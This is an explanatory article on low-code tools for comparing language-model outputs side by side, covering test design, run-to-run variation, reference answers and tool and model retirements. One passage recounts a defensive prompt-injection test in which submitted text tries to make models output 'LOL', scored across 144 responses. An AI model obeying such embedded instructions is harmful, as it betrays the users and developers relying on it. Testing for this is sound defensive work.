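# Low-code evaluation tools for comparing language-model outputs side by side: what they offer and their known limits

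## What is a side-by-side evaluation tool, and why do people want one?

A side-by-side evaluation tool sends the same inputs to several language models, or to one model under several sets of instructions, and shows the answers next to each other. Language models, which power ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that write text in reply to text. Companies that build them into help desks, writing assistants and data software have to pick a model and write instructions for it, and they have to revisit that choice as new models come out. Low-code tools let people compare the answers through forms, tables and menus, with little or no programming.

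### The parts of a comparison

Suppose a shop manager wants a language model to make the staff's blunt customer emails polite before they go out. The manager collects thirty real drafts. Each draft is a *test case*, an input that goes to every candidate. (A test case can also be a sequence of user messages, where each message and the model's reply form a *turn*.) For some drafts, the manager also writes a good version by hand, called a *reference answer*, which the tool can score outputs against.

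The manager then types the instruction "Rewrite this email politely:" followed by a blank, which the tool fills with each draft from the list. A prompt with blanks is a *prompt template*. Most models also accept a *system prompt*, which gives standing instructions before the user's messages, such as "never promise a refund". A *configuration* is one model paired with one template or system prompt. The manager compares configurations rather than models alone, because a cheap model with careful instructions may do better than an expensive one with careless instructions. A *run* is one execution of a configuration on the test cases.

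A *metric* is any rule or procedure that turns an output into a score. Some metrics are simple, such as a word count or a check that the order number is still there. No such simple rule measures politeness, so the manager might use an *LLM judge*, a second large language model (LLM) instructed to score or compare the outputs of the others. A *pairwise comparison* only determines which of two rewrites of the same email is better. The tool combines these scores into an *aggregate score*, which may be a mean, a pass rate or a win rate. An aggregate can hide differences between groups of test cases, so many tools also give scores for *slices*, which are subsets of test cases that share a label such as "complaint" or "Spanish". *Drill-down* means moving from the aggregate to the slices, cases and turns behind it. The manager's own standards may also change during the evaluation, which is called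 *criteria drift*. For example, a phrase that seemed courteous in the first rewrite can become irritating by the fiftieth.

Arawjo, Swoopes and colleagues (2024) asked 21 people to choose a model for rewriting emails professionally. They used *ChainForge*, an open-source tool in which users connect boxes for prompts, models and scores on a canvas. Everyone saw the same stored rewrites of four emails (one began "Why didn't you reply") from three 2023 models, and was told that the model should return only the email and sound very professional. Eight people chose PaLM 2, seven GPT-4 and six Claude 2. One participant praised PaLM 2 because its emails were long, and another rejected it for the same reason. Seeing the outputs side by side made the differences visible, but people still had to decide which ones mattered.

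### Why one trial prompt is not enough

Pasting one email into each chatbot and keeping whichever answers best is an unreliable way to compare them, because the same chatbot may answer differently a minute later. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a weighted list of possibilities. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so its text should be identical every time.

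In practice, a model run at temperature zero often doesn't give the same output every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this to server load. A provider's computers process many users' requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is and affects the order in which the chips add up numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can change the total slightly, and occasionally this changes which token scores highest. According to *GYROval* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different completions from 1,000 runs at temperature zero. With software that removed the effect of batch size, all 1,000 matched.

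Outputs can differ in wording without differing in quality. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 versions of its code per experiment at temperature zero. Every version was correct, and only details such as variable names and comments changed. Wording matters more in emails, because people read the text itself. *LLMbench* (2026) describes a workbench that repeats one prompt 3 to 20 times. In one of its examples, three runs produced 442, 409 and 368 words, a difference that would matter to a manager who wants short emails.

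How far the variation can upset a comparison depends partly on the model. Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, put 41 data-science questions to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a hundred times each. On some of the harder kinds of question its runs split almost evenly between right and wrong, so that a single run was close to a coin toss. Newer models are often steadier. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, asked four current models to choose between a sure payment and an even-odds gamble for 20 units of play money, with 50 repeats at each of eleven sure amounts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the point at which the model switched from gamble to sure payment had a standard deviation under 0.04 units. For Claude Opus 5 it was 0.312. (Mikaelson and colleagues describe Opus 5 as the more stable model, but a larger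 standard deviation means the opposite.)

That was a simple two-way choice. The gap between models is wider on harder work. In *CausalDS* (2026), three models made ten attempts each at 45 data-analysis tasks. GPT-6 Astra's success barely depended on repetition. GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 were almost as likely as Astra to succeed at least once in five attempts, but far less likely to succeed all five times. Running each model once would have made the weaker two look more dependable than they were.

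The number of test cases also matters. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) reran about a hundred short everyday tests on 16 models between 17 and 31 August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on 17 August and lost to it on 23 and 26 August. Their averages over the period were 73% and 72%, nearly a tie, but someone who tested on only one of those days would have seen a winner. A bigger test set reduces this problem. In *GIM* (2026), which uses 820 test items, one run ranked the models much as five runs did.

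If a configuration has an 80% chance of passing each test case, independently every time, its pass rate over 820 cases will typically vary by about 1.4 percentage points from run to run. Over the manager's thirty drafts, it will vary by about 7 points, and averaging three runs reduces that to about 4. These figures are the worst case for an 80% pass rate, because a model that tends to pass the same cases each time will vary less. Still, a five-point lead from one run on thirty test cases is weak evidence that one configuration is better.

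Inputs are the other source of variation. A model that handles an angry complaint well may handle a request for an invoice badly, and the effects of small changes to the instructions are hard to predict. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, found that being polite to the model sometimes improved its performance and sometimes lowered it, with no good way to predict which for a given question. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), slight changes to the input at temperature zero raised the share of distinct outputs from GPT-4o mini, a small older model, from about 24% to 57%. Mikaelson and colleagues found current models much less sensitive, again with one exception. Showing the eleven sure amounts together instead of one at a time moved Opus 5's switching point by about 1.5 units and left the other three where they were.

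### How the responses pile up

So a fair comparison needs several inputs, several wordings and several runs, and these multiply. Arawjo and colleagues give the number of responses as roughly

$$P \times M \times N \times \max(1, C)$$

where $P$ is the number of prompts after the tool has filled in the blanks, $M$ the number of models, $N$ the number of responses per prompt, and $C$ the number of chat histories, meaning earlier conversations that the new prompt continues. A stand-alone prompt has no history, so $C$ is 0, and the "max" turns it into 1 so that the product does not vanish.

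Their worked case concerns a writing assistant with three commands (expand, shorten, rewrite). The developer worries about prompt injection, where text that a user submits contains instructions of its own and the model obeys them. She writes four such attacks, each of which tries to make the model output "LOL". Three commands times four attacks gives 12 prompts, and with four models and three responses per prompt the total is

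$$12 \times 4 \times 3 = 144.$$

A one-line metric checks whether each of the 144 responses starts with "LOL", so nobody has to read them all. Building the whole experiment took fifteen minutes. GPT-4 resisted best and GPT-3.5 came close. In the scenario, the team picks GPT-3.5 because it costs less.

The shop's larger comparison has two templates and thirty drafts, which make 60 prompts. With four models and three runs, that comes to 720 rewrites. Reading them at thirty seconds each takes six hours, and changing one template produces 360 new ones. Comparing the models in pairs is more work, since four models form six pairs and the manager would face 1,080 comparisons. A user can also easily inflate $P$ by accident. ChainForge generates every combination of items from separate lists, so thirty customer names and thirty drafts would make 900 prompts per template. If the names and drafts are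 in the same table, ChainForge keeps each row together and makes only thirty.

Past a few dozen responses, then, most people need metrics to do a first pass, and they inherit whatever errors those metrics make.

### How people managed without such tools

Before designing their tool, Lexara, Palani and Setlur (2026, *LEXARA*) studied how people compared models for conversational visual analytics, software that answers a typed question about data with a chart and an explanation. They interviewed 22 people who develop such software, including engineers, designers and product managers, for an hour each. They also observed 16 data analysts in 45-minute sessions. Each analyst first questioned a data set through a commercial chart-making assistant, rating the replies and correcting them where needed, while a browser extension logged the exchange. The analyst then compared anonymous answers from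 three models to the same requests.

The logged conversations averaged nearly six turns, and later requests depended on earlier ones. After "Show sales by region", an analyst would type "Now break it down by category" and expect the model to keep the region. Some models dropped it, a failure that a test with one prompt and one reply would not catch.

Palani and Setlur drew five challenges from the interviews. Comparisons were fragmented and improvised, with people running one request through several models in separate browser tabs, pasting the results into spreadsheets or slides, and judging screenshots by eye. Public benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers publish scores, did not reflect real use because they left out the vague dates and ambiguous column names that users type. Prompts that worked on demonstration data also broke on a company's own data. Some developers responded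 by scripting tests on their own data, but most of the team could not read the output. One developer said of a benchmark script that "the outputs are JSON logs that PMs can't interpret" (JSON is a text format for data; PMs are product managers). Finally, the usual metrics marked answers as right or wrong when many were partly right, such as a correct chart with a misleading axis or, in the shop's case, a polite email that omits the delivery date.

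The developers came through referrals that began inside one large technology company, and charts are a special case, so we can't tell from the study how common these problems are. But other researchers have found similar habits elsewhere. ChainForge's participants also described switching between tabs, copying responses into spreadsheets and writing their own programs. van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners from different sectors, and 12 of them began with "vibe checks", informal trials that they judged by feel. One, who was building a creative-writing assistant, ran the same kind of prompt for different characters in a "gigantic spreadsheet" and gave each result a mark out of ten. Another generated an Excel sheet of responses from different models, prompts and settings for users to rate, in effect a side-by-side tool. One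 called public benchmarks "bordering on useless" for their purpose. van der Maden and colleagues see the informal checks as a reasonable response to unpredictable software, and think they need better support rather than replacement.

There is some direct evidence of demand. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers and found that 82% had tested models informally on their own prompts or tasks, with side-by-side comparison among the most common methods. It also found that 86% had encountered a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested, and 83% were interested in tools that would make informal testing more structured or automatic. But only 6%, about three people, were non-technical, so the survey mostly shows demand among people with technical skills and provides little evidence about people who cannot program.

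### Between the chat window and the test suite

Arawjo and colleagues place the available software on two axes, one from exploration to systematic testing and the other from code to graphical interfaces. Chat windows and "playgrounds", which are web pages for trying out a prompt, are at the exploratory end. They need no preparation, but the user generally sends one prompt at a time and keeps track of the results without the tool's help. Programmed test suites are at the systematic end. With promptfoo, for example, the user writes prompts and expected outputs in a configuration file and runs the tests from the command line. This suits a team that wants to check before each release that a new prompt has not broken anything. It is a clumsy way to find a good prompt, and colleagues who don't use a command line can't take part.

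With a low-code comparison tool, the user fills in forms, as in a playground, but can also run many prompts through several models, repeat the runs and score the outputs, as in a test suite. People don't always use these features. About half of the people in ChainForge's lab study never got beyond exploring. One of them, an expert Python programmer, built a complete evaluation with a template, a scoring step and a chart, but sent only one prompt through it.

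"Low-code" is a matter of degree, and some parts of a product can be easy to use while others are technical. In Lexara, users choose models and metrics from menus, but they have to supply test cases as structured text files, in JSON or a similar format called YAML. During a two-week trial with six developers of chart software, one participant complained that "the YAML barrier" kept product managers from adding cases. ChainForge has scoring steps that need no code, and it also accepts metrics written in Python or JavaScript for anything unusual. Even its prompt templates, which need no code, use the programming concept of a variable. After watching the five-minute introduction to ChainForge, a participant who had never programmed asked, "what language am I in?" Another, who had never prompted an AI model, found templates easy and attributed this to having programmed.

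## How do you set up a comparison without programming?

ChainForge and Lexara take nearly opposite approaches. ChainForge starts with an empty canvas, on which the user places boxes and joins them with lines. Lexara gives the user a form to fill in. A small version of the shop manager's experiment shows the difference. With four emails, three instructions, three models and three runs, it produces

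$$4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 108$$

responses.

### Connecting boxes in ChainForge

Each box in ChainForge, called a *node*, does one job, and the user picks nodes from an "Add Node" menu. The manager starts with a table node and enters the four emails, one per row, with each customer's order number in a second column.

The instructions go into a text-fields node, one per field:

- "Rewrite this email politely: {email}"
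- "Rewrite this email politely in under 80 words: {email}"
- "Rewrite this email the way a patient shop assistant would: {email}"

The curly brackets mark a blank. Once the manager types {email}, a connection point named "email" appears on the node, and the manager drags a line to it from the table's email column.

A third node, the prompt node, sends text to the models. It has its own template, so the manager types "Return only the finished email. {instruction}" and connects the three instructions to the new blank. ChainForge puts each email into each instruction, and each result into the outer sentence, which gives 12 complete prompts. Because the instructions are templates nested inside another template, the manager can reword the outer sentence once instead of three times. The manager can also test a second version of that sentence by moving the original into a text-fields node and adding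 the new version there, which gives 24 prompts.

In the same prompt node, the manager picks three models from a list, asks for three responses per prompt and presses run. The 12 prompts produce 108 responses, and a fourth instruction would add 36 more. ChainForge's release notes also show comparisons across system messages and temperatures, so the manager could keep one model and vary its standing instructions.

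To score the responses, the manager draws a line from the prompt node to an evaluator node. One kind of evaluator needs no code and makes a single check, such as whether the response contains certain text. Others run a short script or pass the response to an LLM judge. A final line leads to a plot node, which can chart the pass rate for each model. The manager can also skip scoring and read the responses.

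The ChainForge guide describes an "Example Flows" button that opens finished experiments, which beginners can alter instead of starting from nothing. But ChainForge doesn't require a second prompt, a second run or a reference answer, so it doesn't stop users from running a careless experiment.

### Filling in the form in Lexara

The emails can't be used in Lexara, because every Lexara case refers to a table of data and expects a chart. Suppose instead that the manager is choosing a model for an assistant that answers questions about the shop's sales. Four requests, three system prompts, three models and three runs of each combination again make 108 responses. Palani and Setlur describe the form as follows.

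1. The manager uploads two files, one with the sales data and one with the test cases, or picks a ready-made sample from a menu. Lexara supplies a template listing the required fields, and if a file doesn't match, the error message explains how to fix it. A preview table then shows each conversation as one test case, and clicking a plus sign unfolds its turns.
2. The manager writes three system prompts, starting from an example with blanks for the data, the user's request and the format of the chart. Lexara numbers the prompts so that the manager can trace each result back to one of them. In the two-week trial, people tried giving the model a role ("as a data visualization expert"), adding worked examples and writing the prompt in different languages.
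3. The manager ticks three models, for example GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek R1. Lexara offered ten at publication, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Users are encouraged to supply their own API keys, the codes that let a program use a provider's models and bill the user's account.
4. The manager selects metrics, each with a definition that appears when the pointer rests on it. Some of them need an LLM judge, and the menu marks one model as "(recommended)".
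5. The manager types the numbers of the test cases to run, or leaves the field blank to run them all.
6. The manager sets the number of runs, from one to five. The default is three. Palani and Setlur suggest one for a quick check and up to five when reliability matters more.

Pressing "Evaluate" starts the experiment, and a "Stop" button ends it early. The answers and scores appear in a table as they arrive.

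Lexara recommends the strongest judge from outside the families of models under test, because a judge may give higher ratings to outputs from its own family. In this example, that would probably be Claude Opus 4. But the models Palani and Setlur name come from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, so a manager who compared one from each might have no outside judge left.

The default of three runs is a sensible guard against the single-run flukes described earlier, but the test is still small. The 108 responses are spread over nine configurations, which leaves 12 each. At the 80% pass rate used earlier, each configuration's result would typically vary by about 12 percentage points, and five runs would reduce that to about 9. The manager still can't learn how the models handle other requests by repeating the same four.

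### Where the test cases come from

Records of real use, such as the manager's drafts, are the obvious source of test cases. Many of Lexara's cases come from analysts' logged sessions with the chart-making assistant, where the analysts' corrections supplied a better answer to the request. The logs also preserve how people actually type. One analyst asked "Which of these categories had the highest growth?", and the assistant lost track of which categories "these" were. Someone inventing test questions would probably have named the categories.

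A test set drawn from a log will have few examples of requests that people rarely make. Palani and Setlur classified 64 of the analysts' requests by type of chart. Thirty called for bar charts and 18 for line charts, but only four for box plots and three for histograms. A model that failed every histogram would lose few points on a test set with those proportions. A log also reflects its setting. Half of the 16 conversations were about finance, and the analysts were recruited mainly through a conference on visual analytics. People also stop asking for things that the old system did badly, so a log can understate what they want from a new one.

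Another problem with logged conversations is that the user's second message is often a reaction to the first reply. If an analyst wrote "no, I meant net revenue" because the old model had misunderstood, the correction makes little sense when a new model understood the first time. Replaying recorded messages therefore works best when each follow-up would make sense after any reasonable reply.

Experts can fill some of these gaps. An experienced member of the shop's staff will remember the customer who threatened to sue over a garden hose, even if the thirty drafts include nobody like that. Experts can also check the answers. In Lexara, two specialists independently reviewed each expected response, and a third settled their disagreements. The two agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But experts' time is expensive,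 and their cases tend to be clearer than real ones because they know the subject too well to write like a confused customer.

Existing benchmarks take little work to use and come with answers. The ChainForge guide lists 188 ready-made experiments from OpenAI's public collection of tests, and Lexara draws some of its cases from earlier research on charts. A public benchmark can't contain the shop's products or its returns policy. Most chart benchmarks also consist of single requests, according to Palani and Setlur.

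Finally, a language model can write the cases. ChainForge can generate whole tables of data or extend a list that the user has begun, so the manager could type three complaints and ask for thirty more. This is quick, and useful for checking whether an experiment works. However, the new complaints will be the model's imitations, and they will probably be better spelled and more coherent than real ones. Palani and Setlur make much the same objection to public chart benchmarks, whose creators generated the requests artificially. If a model also writes the reference answers, any mistakes in them become part of the standard for judging other outputs.

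Most test sets will have to mix these sources. Palani and Setlur acknowledge that even their mixture is limited to the data, fields of work and kinds of request found in their studies and in existing benchmarks. Labeling each case with its source helps the manager see whether a model that does well on generated complaints also does well on real ones.

### Why every Lexara case needs a reference answer

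In ChainForge, the manager can run the four emails without first deciding what a good rewrite looks like. Lexara requires an expected answer for every request, because its metrics compare the model's output with that answer. Each expected answer includes a structured description of the chart, covering the data fields, the filters, the sort order and how the chart displays them. It also includes a written explanation that describes the chart and states any assumptions behind it.

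An expected answer can include requirements that the user never typed. One analyst asked for the "Top 10 states by profit" and got a chart that wasn't sorted from highest to lowest. The request didn't mention sorting, but the analyst plainly expected it. Lexara can detect that failure only if the expected answer includes the sort order.

The difficulty is that many requests have more than one good answer. Lexara's labels distinguish three reasons for this:

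- In *syntactic* ambiguity, the sentence itself has two readings. "Show top 10 products in furniture by sales region with high profit" could mean products with high profit or regions with high profit.
- In *semantic* ambiguity, a word could refer to several things in the data. An analyst asked for "profit over time" when the data contained only net revenue and cost. The model plotted net revenue, but revenue minus cost would have been at least as reasonable.
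- In *pragmatic* ambiguity, the meaning depends on context, as with "these categories".

Lexara allows several acceptable answers to the same request when there is a good case for them. The profit request could have one expected chart of net revenue and another of revenue minus cost. Lexara's metrics also give partial credit, so an answer that differs slightly from the expected one doesn't score zero. But someone still has to think of the alternatives in advance, so an answer based on a sensible third reading could lose marks.

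The requirement also limits what Lexara is good for. Palani and Setlur describe it as a tool for test sets that a team has already prepared, and leave casual exploration as an open design problem. A manager who wants to try four requests must first write at least four chart descriptions and four explanations.

### Where code comes back

The manager also has to write them as YAML or JSON. Here is a simplified case in YAML, with invented field names:

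```yaml
conversation: shop-01
requests:
  - wording: Show sales by region
    other_wordings:
      - How did each region sell?
    labels:
      chart: bar
    expected:
      fields: [Region, Sales]
      calculation: sum
      sort: descending
      explanation: Total sales for each region, highest first.
```

Most people can read this file, which isn't a program, but writing it is harder. The spaces at the start of each line determine what belongs to what, so a line with two spaces too few can attach the expected answer to the wrong thing or make the file unreadable. A colon followed by a space, as in "Show sales: by region", also breaks the file unless the text is in quotation marks. A real case also needs a fuller description of the chart.

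In the two-week trial, this "YAML barrier" held back designers as well as product managers. Participants suggested a point-and-click screen for entering requests, labels and expected outputs. The six participants, only two of whom were engineers, still used 57 test cases of their own. Palani and Setlur don't break that figure down by job, so the engineers may have written most of them.

ChainForge avoids structured files but needs code elsewhere. The simple evaluator is enough to check one thing. If the manager wants to pass only rewrites that have at most 80 words and still contain the order number, a short Python script is the natural way to do it:

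```python
def evaluate(response):
    short = len(response.text.split()) <= 80
    kept = response.meta['Order number'] in response.text
    return short and kept
```

The second line of the function counts the words. The third looks up the order number in the same table row as the email, although the prompt never used that column. The script fails if the column heading is "Order no." instead of "Order number". An example in the ChainForge release notes uses the same row lookup to mark maths problems, comparing the first few characters of each response with a column called "Expected". That works for a short numerical answer, but it would fail nearly every polite email, since two good rewrites rarely begin the same way.

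ChainForge can use a language model to write a first version of such a script. This helps a manager who can describe the rule but not program it. It helps less with checking the result, because a script that miscounts words still produces a neat chart.

Installation can be technical too. The software developer Simon Willison explains that users start ChainForge on their own computer with one typed command and then enter API keys. He got the OpenAI models to work, but the Anthropic ones returned errors. A programmer would be used to such problems, but the shop manager would probably need help.

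### Should test cases be easier to write?

Palani and Setlur accept that people want easier ways to write cases, such as spreadsheet templates or point-and-click builders, but they worry that simplification could cost "precision and reproducibility", which matter when a team wants to rerun exactly the same test later. They keep the files visible to give users close control over the data and labels.

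The strength of this argument depends on what the simpler tool leaves out. A spreadsheet with one row per request can't easily hold a six-turn conversation, or three acceptable charts for one request. Test authors would be tempted to drop the extra turns and answers, which would make the test less precise. A form could avoid this by having a field for every part of the case and saving the same YAML file, which engineers could still inspect and rerun. The trial didn't compare such a form with the text files, so the loss of precision is a reasonable concern rather than a finding.

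Palani and Setlur propose dividing the work instead of making one tool simple enough for everyone. Engineers would write the formal part of each test, while designers and analysts would contribute the requests and descriptive labels. This makes good use of what each group knows, since an analyst is more likely to know how a sales team phrases things and an engineer is more likely to write the file correctly.

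The reference answer needs input from both engineers and domain experts, because its format is technical but its content often isn't. Whether "profit" means net revenue or revenue minus cost is a business question, and an engineer who settles it alone while writing the file may get it wrong. Domain experts therefore need a say in the expected answers as well as the requests, and a way to read the finished case. Dividing the work this way also brings back a delay that low-code tools should remove, since a product manager with a new case has to wait for an engineer.

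### Choosing ready-made tests in EKA-EVAL

Setting up a test is much easier when someone else has already written the cases. *EKA-EVAL* (Sinha, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that runs more than 55 standard benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, reading comprehension and programming. Twenty-three of them test languages other than English, with an emphasis on Indian languages that most evaluation software neglects.

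In its web interface, the user picks a model and the benchmarks to run. A settings panel controls the temperature and graphics processor use, and an editor lets the user change the prompts without opening a configuration file. A dashboard shows progress and then the scores, and a leaderboard compares models in charts. The user can open a failed question to see the prompt, the wrong answer and a language model's explanation of what probably went wrong.

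None of this requires code, but all eleven people who tested it were computer-science graduate students, so the study doesn't show how someone without technical training would manage. The shop manager could use it to find out which of three models is best at reading comprehension in Tamil, which might matter if the shop has Tamil-speaking customers. The manager still wouldn't know whether the model leaves the order number out of an apology.

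To test the emails themselves, the manager would have to add them as a custom benchmark. The interface has an option for this, but EKA-EVAL defines its benchmarks in JSON files. The file for one set of science questions in eleven languages specifies the data, the prompt template, the number of worked examples and the Python function that does the scoring. The standard scores Sinha and colleagues list include accuracy and exact match with the expected answer. None of them measures politeness, so someone would also have to write a new scoring function.

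## Which tools are available at the end of 2026, and what happens when one closes?

Google's Stax would probably let the shop manager evaluate the emails with the least technical work. Wiltberger's *Stop “vibe testing” your LLMs. It's time for real evals* (2025) describes it as a web tool that accepts test cases as a CSV file, which any spreadsheet program can save. The manager could also type the drafts and reference answers directly into Stax. It has ready-made LLM judges for qualities such as coherence and conciseness, and users can write their own.

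According to InfoQ's *Google Stax Aims to Make AI Model Evaluation Accessible for Developers*, the user builds a judge by picking a model and writing instructions that define categories, each with a score between 0 and 1. For politeness, the manager might give "courteous" 1, "curt" 0.5 and "rude" 0. Stax can fill blanks in the instructions with the draft, the rewrite, the reference answer or the earlier conversation. The user then compares the judge's scores with a trusted person's and adjusts the instructions until the two mostly agree. Stax works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, DeepSeek and Google, among others.

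Google launched Stax in August 2025 as an experiment, free during its beta, and said it might charge later. There is no sign that Google has closed it, but these descriptions are more than a year old, so the manager should check whether it is still open and on what terms. Google also said it would not train its models on users' data. However, the manager's email drafts contain customers' names, and any draft that Stax sends to another company's model falls under that company's policy.

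Stax, ChainForge and Promptfoo send test cases to the models, while some other tools start from existing answers. One of these is Google's *LLM Comparator*, a web page for analyzing a finished comparison between two models, two prompts or two tunings of one model. Google also supplies a Python library for producing the comparison. PAIR, the Google research group that made the tool, archived its code on 12 February 2026, according to the project page, PAIR-code's *LLM Comparator*. People can still copy and run the code, but PAIR is unlikely to fix faults.

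Label Studio is a program for labeling data. With the template in its *Side-by-Side LLM Output Comparison*, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and clicks the better one. Anyone can do this, but someone first has to paste in a block of markup and supply the prompts and answers as JSON.

*LLMbench* is a browser tool for reading two answers closely rather than scoring them. It can highlight words that appear in only one answer, or mark hedges such as "perhaps". For some models it also shows how probable each token was. In an answer about an essay by Italo Calvino, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "concerning", which had a probability of about 12%, although "the", "through" and "in" were all more probable. This view doesn't work with Claude because Anthropic doesn't release its token probabilities.

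Another LLMbench feature makes small changes to a prompt and measures how many words the new answer shares with the original answer. Adding a period to the Calvino prompt left an overlap of 33%, and adding "step by step" left 41%. Much of this difference could be chance, because five answers to the unchanged prompt overlapped by only 42% on average. Users therefore need to repeat the original prompt to judge whether a change in wording had an effect.

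Some model providers have built their own evaluation screens. OpenAI's was called Evals. Its guide uses the example of sorting support tickets into "Hardware", "Software" and "Other". The user uploads a file that pairs each ticket with the right label ("My monitor won't turn on!" is "Hardware"). A *grader*, OpenAI's word for a metric, then checks whether the model's answer matches the label.

| Tool | How cases go in | Models | Scoring | Conversations | Code needed | Status, December 2026 |
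|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stax | CSV file or typed in | Several providers, plus custom connections | Ready-made and custom LLM judges, human ratings | Judge can read earlier turns | None for ordinary use | Experimental at launch in 2025; not confirmed open |
| Promptfoo | Configuration file | Many providers | Rules, similarity scores, LLM judges | Yes, in the file | Configuration file and command line | Open source; OpenAI agreed to buy it in March 2026 |
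| ChainForge | Tables and text fields | Several providers | Simple checks, scripts, LLM judges | Can continue earlier conversations | Little, but scripts for unusual metrics | Open source |
| LLM Comparator | File of finished answers | Any two | Scores from the file, text comparisons | Built for single prompts | Python to prepare the file | Code archived in February 2026 |
| Label Studio template | JSON file of finished answers | Any two | A person's choice | One prompt, two answers | Markup and JSON | Available |
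| LLMbench | Typed in, one prompt at a time | Two at a time | Word counts and overlap, no quality score | Built for single prompts | None, but needs API keys | Open source |
| OpenAI Evals | Structured data file | Mainly OpenAI's | Exact match, similarity scores, LLM judges | A prompt can hold several messages | Little in the dashboard | Shutdown scheduled for 30 November 2026 |

### The end of OpenAI Evals

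On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, subject to closing conditions. It planned to use Promptfoo's technology in Frontier, its platform for building "AI coworkers", mainly to test them for security problems such as prompt injection and data leaks. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo reported that more than 350,000 developers had used the program, with 130,000 using it each month. They promised to keep it open source and to keep supporting other companies' models.

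That promise matters because the purchase would give OpenAI control of a program that people use to compare its models with its rivals'. Users can't force OpenAI to keep the promise, but anyone can inspect how the open-source version computes its scores. If OpenAI dropped support for a rival's models, other programmers could continue from a copy, though they would have to keep updating it as providers changed their systems.

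On 3 June, OpenAI announced that it was ending Evals and recommended Promptfoo instead. Under the timetable in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, existing evaluations became read-only on 31 October, and the dashboard and API shut down on 30 November. OpenAI set the same November date for ending reusable prompts, which users could store on its platform, and told users to move the text into their application code.

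By 18 November, OpenAI was listing Evals as read-only. *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI had scheduled the shutdown for 30 November. It makes sense to treat Evals as closed, although the evidence is the schedule rather than a confirmed shutdown.

Gonzales warns that teams that run tests automatically before each release can easily see a failed test but may miss one that never ran, especially if the release system still shows a green light. If the system treats zero failures as a pass, a closed evaluation service could look like a perfect result. A team can guard against this by also checking that the expected number of test cases ran.

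### From a dashboard to a configuration file

In its migration guide, *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo*, OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that Promptfoo isn't the same interface in another tool. Users managed their tests and results on OpenAI's website. With Promptfoo, they write a configuration file and run it from the command line. For one of the manager's emails and two models, the file might look like this:

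```yaml
prompts:
  - "Rewrite this email politely: {{email}}"
providers:
  - openai:gpt-6-luna
  - openai:gpt-6.1-sol
tests:
  - vars:
      email: Why didn't you reply about order 4417?
    assert:
      - type: contains
        value: "4417"
      - type: llm-rubric
        value: Sounds courteous and does not promise a refund
```

The two entries under "assert" are the metrics. One checks that the order number is still there, and the other gives an LLM judge its instructions. The user then types two commands:

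```
promptfoo eval -c promptfooconfig.yaml --no-cache
promptfoo view
```

The first runs the test with fresh answers, and the second opens the results on the user's own computer.

As with Lexara's files, the manager could probably read this file and reword the judge's instructions, but would need a programmer to set up and run the test. Another command checks the file for errors, and the manager could read the results in the viewer. According to the guide, some screen-based work, such as reviewing data sets and refining prompts, stays on OpenAI's platform.

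Programmers gain more from the move because they can store the test next to the application's code, run it automatically after every change, and keep the file if a website closes. The Evals dashboard was easier for non-programmers, but their work depended on OpenAI continuing to run it.

When moving a test from Evals to Promptfoo, OpenAI tells users to rebuild each grader as well as copy the prompts, and to check each grader before relying on it, particularly if it uses an LLM judge. It also warns that similarity scores, which measure how close an output is to the reference answer, may differ between the two systems. With a pass mark of 0.8, the same output might pass in Evals with 0.82 and fail in Promptfoo with 0.78. Anyone looking only at the pass rate would wrongly conclude that the model had become worse.

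Running old outputs through the new graders can catch this. If the manager saved thirty rewrites with their old scores, a person can review any that switch between pass and fail and decide which score is right. New rewrites wouldn't work as well, because the outputs would change along with the graders.

Exporting existing tests from Evals was not straightforward either. In *Deprecation notice* on OpenAI's forum, cboisen asked where to find the button that, according to the guide, would export a ready-to-run Promptfoo configuration. The only export cboisen could find produced a JSONL file (one JSON record per line). Someone replied that this file contained the results of a finished run but not enough information to recreate the test, and that some types of evaluation couldn't be exported as a configuration. OpenAI's guide now covers rebuilding the test by hand.

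### When the models retire

Providers also retire models, so a team that keeps a complete copy of its test may still be unable to repeat it. The ChainForge experiment on prompt injection, for example, included GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI scheduled the remaining versions of both for shutdown by 23 October 2026, and by 18 November they were no longer on its list of upcoming retirements. Someone rebuilding the experiment today could run the same 12 prompts but would have to choose other models.

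Lexara's users will soon have the same problem, because OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, two of the models in the earlier Lexara example, on 11 December 2026. The manager will still be able to read a saved comparison between them, but won't be able to run them again to check whether, say, a five-point lead after three runs was luck, or to try them on a new kind of request.

The recommended replacements change quickly too. In August, OpenAI recommended replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.6 Sol, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A team that had already tested GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to decide whether to test GPT-6.1 Sol as well.

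OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and it gave GPT-5's users exactly that. But on 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, only three months later. One user complained on OpenAI's developer forum that this was less than the required notice. Going by the dates, the complaint looks justified, unless OpenAI is relying on its exception for safety and compliance concerns or counts these models as specialized variants, for which it promises only three months.

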